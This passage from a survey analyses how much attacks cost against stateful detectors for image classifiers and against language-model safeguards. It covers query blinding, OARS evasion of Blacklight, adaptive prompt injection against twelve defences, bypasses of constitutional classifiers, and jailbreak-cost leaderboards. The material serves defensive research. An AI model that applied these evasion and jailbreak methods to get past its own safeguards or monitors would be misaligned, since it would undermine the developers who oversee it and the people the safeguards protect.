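2. Find the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and average their distances from the new one.
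3. If the average is below a threshold, cancel the account and clear its history.

Comparing the pixels directly would be easier to evade, because rotating an image slightly changes most of its pixels. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder with the loss

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it, and e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two different images. The first term pulls the copies together, and the second pushes different images apart until the distance between them reaches m. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger it if they arrived as queries in random order.

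An attacker who loses an account can open another and continue, so Chen and colleagues measured success by the number of accounts needed to find one adversarial example. They assumed that each account requires some resource, such as a valid credit card or phone number. They tested attackers who saw only the model's labels and aimed for a particular wrong one. Unmodified attacks always succeeded eventually, but they lost an account about every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can react, so it caught these attacks almost as early as it could.

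They then designed a method, which they called query blinding, to evade their own detector. An attacker who wants the model's answer for an image x sends an altered version instead, chosen so that the detector will not match it with earlier queries and the model will still give the same answer. Simple forms of query blinding change the brightness or contrast. The strongest form uses an auto-encoder, a second neural network trained to produce varied versions of an image that keep its label.

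| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts used | Accounts if the detector compares pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | not reported |
| Boundary Attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | not reported |
| NES with small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| NES with larger brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| NES with the auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |

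The last two rows show that, against stronger disguises, the encoder made the attacker use about eight times as many accounts as a comparison of pixels did. The attacker cannot easily practise against the encoder, because the service never reveals an encoding. The attacker learns only whether an account has been cancelled, which Chen and colleagues calculated gives at most about 5.6 bits of information per account.

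An attacker could also keep a single account and wait for old queries to drop out of the history. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that would trigger 97 detections takes more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with random images. That takes about 970,000 queries, or roughly $1,500 at the $1.50 per thousand that Google charged for image recognition. Without the defence, the same attack would cost about $20. Both calculations favour the attacker by assuming that they know which query would trigger the detector.

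The method cannot detect an attacker who prepares adversarial examples offline on another model, so Chen and colleagues combined it with adversarial training on examples made for other networks. This cut the success rate of one offline attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The method also does not help against an attacker who will accept any misclassified image. The classifier tested was 92% accurate, so trying random images would produce an error after about 13 attempts.

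### Independent tests of the account count

Two other teams tested the detector and reached much less favourable conclusions. Li and colleagues found that it flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries, and that attackers who continued with new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. These results are consistent with the original ones, because a detector that clears its history after each alarm and then needs 50 more queries before it can raise another can flag at most about one query in 51. Chen and colleagues thought that needing hundreds of accounts would be a real obstacle, whereas Li and colleagues assumed that attackers could open as many as they liked.

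Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that better attacks also needed far fewer accounts. Six attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average, including one account for checking what kind of defence was in place. The attack that needed the fewest accounts used the model's scores and accepted any wrong label, which makes the task easier. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels and targets a particular one, is a fairer comparison. It needed 1,063 queries and 21 accounts, compared with 97 accounts for the best attack that Chen and colleagues had found. The comparison is still rough because the two attacks measure distance differently.

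### Fingerprints that work across accounts

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight, which compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them. An attacker therefore gains nothing by opening extra accounts, and an honest user whose image resembles somebody else's has one query rejected instead of losing an account.

Comparing every new image with millions of old ones would be slow, so Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

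1. Round the pixel values to steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for large photographs). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. Pass each run through a hash function, which turns it into a number that nobody can practically convert back. A secret random value called a salt prevents outsiders from calculating the same numbers.
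4. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if more than 25 of them match any stored fingerprint.

If an attacker alters a few pixels, most of the runs stay the same, so most of the fingerprint is unchanged. The defender can search the fingerprints in a few milliseconds, and a million of them take up about 2 gigabytes.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rate was below 0.1%. The fastest attack would have taken about three years if the attacker had stopped after each rejection and waited for the daily reset of the database.

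Feng and colleagues repeated the main experiment with six standard attacks and also found a 0% success rate for all of them. This independently supports Blacklight's result against attackers who don't adapt to the defense. Query blinding with random rotations, shifts and zooms also mostly failed, but one attack sometimes succeeded within a couple of queries.

### Learning from rejections

Feng and colleagues noticed that a rejection gives the attacker information about the detector. An attacker can send similar pairs of images and find out how different they must be to get through. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), uses this to improve existing attacks. For estimating a gradient, it works as follows:

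1. Send several copies of the current image with random noise of medium strength, and count the rejections.
2. If there are too many, increase the noise; otherwise reduce it. Continue with a binary search until the noise is about as weak as the detector will accept.
3. Estimate the gradient with noise of that strength, and replace each rejected query with a new random one.

OARS then adjusts the size of the attack's steps in the same way. It changes the image only as much as necessary, so the model's answers remain informative, whereas query blinding often distorts an image so much that the answers become useless.

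OARS raised the success rate of NES against Blacklight from 0% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on ImageNet, with attacks averaging 1,540 and 10,551 queries respectively. Feng and colleagues tested two other systems that reject similar queries, one for images and one for malware, and some version of OARS beat each one at least 99% of the time. Attackers with less information found it harder. On ImageNet, attackers who saw only labels and wanted a particular wrong label beat Blacklight half the time, using 28,000 to 38,000 queries. Even so, the defence added at most about $18 to the price of an attack at commercial rates.

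When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight also reject less similar pairs of queries, its false positive rate on about a million images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining two detectors did not help much either, because OARS treats the pair as a single detector and adapts to it. Feng and colleagues also considered returning random answers instead of rejecting queries, but an attacker might then get a wrong label by sending the same unaltered image twice.

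### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

The same six researchers also examined why stricter settings are expensive. In Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, they proved a limit on any detector that flags two images when their features are closer than a threshold τ. The features can be any description of an image, provided that the distance between two descriptions is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images. For an attacker who adds random noise δ, and a false positive rate f,

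detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − f) )

where M is the average distance between two natural images.

The proof has two steps. First, if the threshold τ were greater than K_U·M/(1 − f), the detector would match too many pairs of harmless images and exceed its false positive rate. Second, if the noise is longer than τ/K_L, the altered image always escapes detection. A defender who wants fewer false alarms has to lower the threshold, which lets attackers escape with less noise.

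This limit allows near-perfect detection of ordinary attacks with almost no false alarms. It falls noticeably below 100% only when the noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated photographs, and Li and colleagues had found attack queries to be at least 20 times closer together than that. In practice the trade-off between detection and false alarms is worse, partly because f applies to a single pair of images. If a service compares each query with a million independent earlier ones, a false positive rate of one in a million per pair gives a harmless query a 63% chance of matching at least one of them.

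Hooda and colleagues compared up to a million images using the features of Blacklight and of a similar detector called PIHA. As the noise in the attack queries became stronger, both detectors needed a higher false positive rate to catch the same share of them. On ImageNet, both performed poorly once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Stronger noise also makes the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate, so evading the detector this way tends to take more queries.

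### Newer detectors

One response to OARS is to compare images more reliably. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, adapted the image encoder of CLIP, a large public model, by training it to recognise altered and adversarial versions of the same picture. They reported that it detected more than 99% of attacks within five queries. When the system finds a match, it can return its stored answer to the earlier query instead of a rejection, so the attacker doesn't receive the rejections that OARS relies on. An attacker who receives the same scores for two different images might still guess that the system has matched them.

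The theorem of Hooda and colleagues covers detectors that rely on similarity alone. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second source of evidence, the scores that the model gave to similar queries. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Successive frames from a security camera also look alike, but their scores should vary independently. The system finds similar queries using fingerprints with extra randomness, collects at least 15 of them, and applies a standard statistical test for a trend in their scores.

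This greatly reduced false alarms in their experiments. Given 100 sequences of camera images, Blacklight flagged all 100 in the CIFAR-10 tests and 96 in the ImageNet tests, while the new system flagged none. Both systems detected all 100 attack sequences. Blacklight's weakness does not show up in tests on collections of unrelated photographs, such as those Li and colleagues used.

The claim that the new detector resists OARS has weaker support. Lee and colleagues report that two OARS attacks never succeeded within 50,000 queries, but elsewhere in the paper they write that OARS succeeds only with so much noise that the attack loses its purpose. These statements are compatible if they counted only images with small changes as successes. To get past the first stage on ImageNet, one of the attacks needed more than twice as much noise as it did against Blacklight.

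Their tests used only 20 images from each dataset and left out the OARS version of NES, which had been among the most successful against Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, their OARS attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. On ImageNet, the attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time, closer to the original 50% and 38%. The ImageNet results are independent evidence that OARS can beat Blacklight, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the attacks were weaker than they could have been. Wang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each tested their own detectors.

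Lee and colleagues also found a simpler way to evade Blacklight. They picked one random pixel in each run of values and shifted it by one rounding step, which changes nearly every number in the fingerprint. Li and colleagues had tried a related idea and concluded that the changes would soon exceed the perturbation bound.

### When some queries cost more than others

Attack papers usually report the total number of queries, as if all queries were equally risky for the attacker. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that this is misleading for classifiers that filter forbidden material. When someone tries to get a pornographic image past a filter, each version the filter flags may lead to slower service or a closed account, while versions it accepts attract no attention. Attacks available at the time sent many versions that would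 be flagged, because they searched on both sides of the decision boundary.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the attacks to stay mostly on the accepted side, which reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the redesigned attacks needed moderately more queries in total, but others needed many more. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, the redesigned attacks could send millions of ordinary queries for every hundred flagged ones.

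Whether it is worthwhile for an attacker to make more queries so that fewer are flagged depends on the prices. As an invented example, suppose that a service closes an account after 50 flagged queries, that a new account costs $0.50, and that a thousand queries cost $1.50, flagged or not. An attack with 10,000 queries, 700 of them flagged, costs $15 in fees and $7 in accounts. A stealthier attack with a million queries, 100 of them flagged, costs $1,500 in fees and $1 in accounts. The stealthier attack is cheaper only if each flagged query costs the attacker more than about $2.48, which could happen if the service closed accounts much sooner or checked identities before opening new ones.

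A human investigator might not need many flagged queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, points out that even the few hundred flagged queries that remain in the stealthy versions of the attacks are enough to alert a defender. The number needed for an alarm depends on how often honest users trigger the filter, which these experiments did not measure.

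### The price of many accounts

If a service bans an account after b queries and each account costs a dollars, an attack that needs Q queries uses about Q/b accounts and costs a·Q/b dollars. In this invented example, the attack needs 20,000 queries:

| What changes | Queries needed | Queries before a ban | Price per account | Accounts | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20,000 | 50 | $0.50 | 400 | $200 |
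| More efficient attack | 1,000 | 50 | $0.50 | 20 | $10 |
| Faster detection | 20,000 | 10 | $0.50 | 2,000 | $1,000 |
| Slower detection | 20,000 | 500 | $0.50 | 40 | $20 |
| Cheaper accounts | 20,000 | 50 | $0.05 | 400 | $20 |
| Dearer accounts | 20,000 | 50 | $5.00 | 400 | $2,000 |

The effects of these changes multiply, so a more efficient attack and cheaper accounts together bring the price down to $1. If only half the attacks succeed, each success costs twice as much. Query fees are extra, and if a thousand queries cost $1.50, 20,000 cost $30.

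The defender has some influence over all three numbers. Returning only labels raises the number of queries an attack needs, because the attacker learns less from each one. A service that has to return scores can distort them, although attackers may adapt to this too. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) studied one such method, which kept the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier under attack at 61.7%. Accuracy fell to 41.5% when the attack alternated between following the distorted scores and doing the opposite.

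The price of an account is harder to control, because attackers can use the same proof of identity for several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculated the saving in *Identity Amortization*. If a resource such as a SIM card costs K and can support m accounts, and each account has a further cost c, the price per account is K/m + c.

Maleki and colleagues applied this to 2013 and 2014 prices for phone-verified Google accounts. A code that verified one account cost $0.14, and a SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42. They assumed that each card could support five accounts, because investigators had found that 58% of the abusive accounts used phone numbers shared by five or more accounts. An e-mail address and a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) added $0.0057 per account. An account with its own code therefore cost about $0.146, while accounts that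 shared a card cost $0.034 to $0.090 each. A defender who priced every account separately would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

At these prices, the 400 accounts in the example would cost about $58 with separate codes, but $13 to $36 with shared cards. The cheapest verified accounts sold for $0.085 at the time, which is consistent with sharing. The figures are old, and Maleki and colleagues could update only the price of the codes, which averaged $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain in the year to July 2025. With those prices, the overestimate ranged from a factor of 1.18 to 4.32.

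Limiting the number of accounts per phone number can remove the saving from sharing a card. If a card costs $0.42 and a single code costs $0.14, sharing a card among three accounts is no cheaper than buying three codes, so a cap of three would raise the price of the 400 accounts from $36 back to $58. If the card costs as little as the code, only a cap of one removes the saving. A cap does not affect honest people who need one account, but it can exclude people who share a phone or have good reasons for several accounts.

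Raising prices can hurt honest users more than attackers. In the same calculation, adding a cent to the price of a code raised the cost for an honest user who bought one but did not affect an attacker who used shared cards. A cap also cannot raise the price per account above that of the cheapest separate verification, which in this case is about $0.15, far below the $0.50 assumed in the example.

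### Charging for queries with computing time

A service can also make queries take more computation by requiring proof of work, in which the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it can read the model's answer. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposed this against model extraction, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The service estimates how much information each account has gained from its queries and gives harder puzzles to accounts that have gained an unusual amount. The answers stay as accurate as before, and most honest users should get easy puzzles.

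This could help against some attacks that stateful detection misses, because an attacker with a copied model can prepare adversarial examples offline. But the system estimates the information gained per account, so an attacker could try to keep the puzzles easy by spreading queries over many accounts. How practical that is would again depend on the price of accounts.

Without a way to tell users apart, the charge has to be the same for everyone, and a charge high enough to deter attackers is a heavy burden on honest users. Suppose an hour of computing costs an attacker $0.05 (again an invented figure). For 20,000 queries to cost $200, each puzzle would have to take 12 minutes, and few honest users would wait that long for a label. If each puzzle took one second instead, the attack would need less than six hours of computing and cost about 28 cents. Maleki and colleagues cite a similar conclusion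 that Laurie and Clayton reached about e-mail, that only a charge that would also burden legitimate senders could deter spammers with large numbers of hijacked computers.

### From counts to deterrence

Counts of queries and accounts help to estimate C, the attacker's cost in the inequality s·V > C + d·L, but they do not show whether anyone would give up. The attackers in these experiments were programs with a fixed budget, which had no money to lose and could not decide that the attack was not worth the trouble. A cost of $200 would deter someone who expected to gain $50, but not the fraudster from the earlier example, whose successful forgery was worth $1,000, especially if the same forgery worked more than once.

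The counts also give little information about d and L. A ban is a serious loss to someone who has used an account for years, but it takes little more than the price of a new account from someone who bought theirs that morning. Blacklight's rejections do not penalise attackers, although its records could help a company trace them. The counts do not carry over easily to other kinds of input, because nearly all of them come from image classifiers, where two versions of a picture are easy to compare.

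A published count is at best an upper limit on what the cheapest attack requires, and better attacks can lower it quickly, as they did when the number of accounts needed fell from 97 to 21 or fewer. An attacker who can train a good enough substitute model for $30 also has no reason to care whether a query-based attack costs $200 or $2,000.

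## Red-team tests of language-model safeguards and the price of a jailbreak

Jailbreaks are harder to count and compare than attacks on image classifiers, because two versions of the same trick may have almost no words in common. Researchers therefore test language-model safeguards by letting people, or other language models, rewrite an attack until it works. Two large sets of such tests seem to contradict each other. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking all 12 defences they examined, most of them more than 90% of the time. Three months later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on its newest safeguard had produced no jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

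### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Three of the 12 defences change the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an automatically optimised instruction that discourages harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that flag suspicious text. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on hidden signals.

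Nasr and colleagues attacked language-model safeguards with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teamers. In all four kinds of attack, the attacker writes or generates new versions of a prompt, scores them on the defended system, keeps the most promising and repeats.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model made five attempts in each session, and the training program adjusted its weights after comparing many sessions. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro read earlier attempts and wrote eight new versions at a time, and a second model graded their progress from 1 to 10. The search could send up to 800 queries per target.

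Retraining on known attacks gave almost no protection. The fixed attacks supplied with the AgentDojo benchmark had a 2% success rate against MetaSecAlign, but the search had a 96% success rate. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against Circuit Breakers every time and against RPO 98% of the time. The table shows results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding targets on which the search failed.

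| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it cut the number of user tasks the assistant completed by about half. The successful injections often looked like routine office instructions, so a filter that caught them would also have flagged many honest messages. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search succeeded against it 75% of the time.

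More than 500 people took part in the human contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They tried to make a simulated assistant carry out a harmful action, and could watch its reasoning and tool use as it read their text. In every challenge, at least one person succeeded. On a subset of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, the participants together succeeded on all 29 and the search on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

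Most submissions failed. In the challenge with PromptGuard, 1% to 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. The success rate for the same contest can therefore be 100% if one counts targets, or a few per cent if one counts submissions. For five of the six models in that challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference may be due to who took part or how much they had practised.

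### Trying again

An adaptive attacker makes more attempts than a fixed test and learns from each answer. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured these two effects separately. They had a language model make ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. Against an undefended Qwen2.5-7B, success rose from 34% with a fixed set of prompts to 74% with the adaptive attacker. Their own defence marks the user's text as data, adds a safety reminder and has the model review its answer in a fresh context. With this defence, success rose from 10% to 45%.

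Most of the increase came from repeated attempts, since the attacker's first attempt did about as well as the fixed prompts. In a smaller test with 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the replies and knew only that each attempt had failed still succeeded on 70 without the defence and on 41 with it. Hiding the model's refusals would therefore have achieved little. The attacker and the models it attacked were all small, so a more capable attacker might learn more from the replies.

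*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in agents that browse websites. The researchers built pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to a harmful sign-in page, permission request or download. The harmful destination was in the page's code but not in the screenshot that many defences inspect. A language model revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds using the defence's explanations. Across 21 combinations of agent and defence, the agents completed the harmful action about 92% of the time on average.

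### Classifiers for questions and answers

Anthropic designed its constitutional classifiers to prevent universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrower aim than most of these defences have. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed answers to nearly every question in a long technical process, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little help to them.

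Their method starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example questions and answers for each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. The researchers then train two classifiers on the results. The input classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers. The output classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold.

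Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. A grading program compared each answer with a list of expected technical details and passed it if it contained at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answer. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Some participants obtained harmful information, but nobody got passing answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required about the same level of detail as an unprotected model's answer, nobody got more than six.

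One participant seemed to have succeeded, but had benefited from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the output. A red team therefore has to test the whole system, not just the classifier.

The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. Human testers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, so the figures do not describe a single system that was both practical and heavily tested.

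### Reading the whole exchange at lower cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how red-teamers later got past separate input and output classifiers. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through a long harmless text. Others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless unless read with the question. Such attacks can make the model less capable; two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

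An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question, so the disguise is easier to recognise. It takes about 50% more computation to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the researchers built a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there only triggers a second check.

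A first stage that misses attacks would undermine the whole system. Bayoumi and colleagues abandoned a design in which a classifier decided which prompts needed protection. The classifier had cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage flagged the vast majority of the attacks collected in internal tests and sent about a tenth of all traffic to the second stage.

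The newest version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. For each token t, it calculates

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is the list of activations in the model's layers, and W and b are numbers learned in training. A higher score means that the exchange looks more harmful. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open model of 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

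The training labels show only whether an exchange as a whole was harmful, but the probe has to judge it while the model is still writing. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared opening. To avoid this, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens, which gives z̄_t, and weight each position's share of the training loss by

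w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_k)

where the sum runs over all positions k in the exchange. A position with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless in both conversations at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is heavily penalised. The averaging prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer.

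If the probe's score is high enough, a larger exchange classifier also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. Combining image detectors had brought much smaller gains.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

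| System | Computation compared with the earlier pair | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The fortyfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the exchange classifier, and the saving relative to the earlier pair is about 29-fold. They measured the 0.05% refusal rate, or 500 per million requests, by running the newest system on a month of real traffic from December 2025 without letting it block anything. Some of the requests it would have refused may have been real attacks.

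The tests provide only weak evidence that the newest system is more robust than the others, although the savings in computation are much better established. If the newest system had been exactly as vulnerable as the two earlier systems, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation treats queries as independent, which they are not. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

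### Why the results differ

The two groups defined success differently. In most of their tests, Nasr and colleagues could write a new attack for each target. Anthropic's participants needed a single strategy that drew detailed answers to every question. A strategy with an independent 90% chance of success on each of eight questions would succeed on all eight only 43% of the time. Success on one real question is not independent of success on another, but a 90% success rate for individual targets is compatible with a low rate of universal jailbreaks.

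Nasr's attackers had unusually good information. The search received each filter's confidence score as well as its decision, and the attacking model in the reinforcement-learning tests could read the method section of the paper describing the defence. An outsider attacking a commercial service does not normally see these scores. Bayoumi's experiment suggests that an attacker with less feedback could still succeed by trying more often, if the service allows repeated attempts.

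The attackers' resources also differed. Nasr's team gave attackers plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence is not secure if someone can break it by running a cluster of processors for a day. Anthropic measured what its bounty participants could find with the time and tools they had. More determined attackers did better. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers. They report no such result for the version with a probe.

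The defences' tasks also differed in difficulty. Three of the four filters that Nasr's team tested were small language models trained to recognise injections and jailbreaks in general. Anthropic adapted much larger models to one subject, and they could check the answers as well as the questions. Weapon instructions are easier to recognise from their content than an injected instruction to send an e-mail, which may be what another user wants. Ball and colleagues' theorem about low-compute filters does not cover the probe, which reads the model's internal activity.

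Nasr's team left out one promising group of defences against prompt injection. These make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction cannot add a new action. In most of the team's chosen scenarios, the attacks would have been certain to fail against these defences. However, the defences suit only tasks that the agent can plan in advance. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's e-mail requests, for instance, it cannot plan its actions before reading the e-mail.

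Anthropic tested its own product, so it had an interest in the outcome, but it disclosed failures as well as successes. An independent comparison of several companies' models followed in July 2026.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research organisation that had also tested versions of Anthropic's safeguards, estimated the price of a universal jailbreak for leading models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. Some blocks carry the harmful request, while others add a persona, a false claim of authority or an encoding. They can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

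They tested these combinations on requests about chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons, and about cyberattacks. They first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that stage, they tried it on all 72 requests for the subject. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

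| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated price of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The price is an estimate for a hypothetical attacker who tries random combinations one after another. Leaving aside a correction for near-duplicates, it is roughly

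price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried before one works

The attacker first tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. If it passes, the attacker sends another 95 requests, for a total of 103, to confirm that it works at least 75% of the time. Suppose that a tenth of the combinations pass the first test, one in 16 is universal and each request costs 20 cents. The attacker then needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination, or about 280 requests to find a universal one, which costs $56. Without the first test, the price would be about $330. FAR.AI estimates that the first test reduced the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for chemical weapons from $719 to $102.

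Where no combination worked, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound on the cost of $14,200 per subject. When 1,000 random combinations all fail, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. The cost bound applies only to an attacker who searches the same collection at random, and a better method could be much cheaper. The bound is the same for every model and subject without a success, so it does not show which is hardest to break. For biological weapons, the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

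The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and use its answers to improve the attack. FAR.AI left them out because running them for every model and subject would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, and Nasr's team used them to break defences that had resisted fixed attacks. FAR.AI's failure to find a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore shows only that these models resisted fixed combinations of common tricks, and the price of an adaptive attack on them remains unknown.

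The estimates include only the fees for using the models. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out labour and the risk of losing an account. They also don't account for expertise. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal for Grok 4.5, so someone with that experience would need only one or two tries.

An automated grader decided which answers counted as successes. Compared with human judgements on 600 examples, it missed 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes. Neither the grader nor the human judges checked whether the dangerous instructions were correct. Anthropic's test with science questions suggests that a jailbroken model may give worse answers, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of quality disappeared as models became more capable.

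If two models are equally useful for a harmful project, an attacker can choose the one that is cheaper to jailbreak, so stronger safeguards on the other do not raise the attacker's costs. Hardening a model still prevents misuse of that model, and it raises the attacker's costs if the model is much more capable than the alternatives.

### Effort per success

A low success rate can coexist with a low price if each attempt is cheap. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine the two in one measure:

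cost per success = mean effort per target / success rate

Suppose an attacker makes an average of ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and succeeds on 20. Including the failed requests, that is 1,000 attempts for 20 successes, or 50 per success. In the attacker's inequality, s·V > C + d·L, this corresponds to C/s, the value of V at which an attacker who faces no penalty breaks even.

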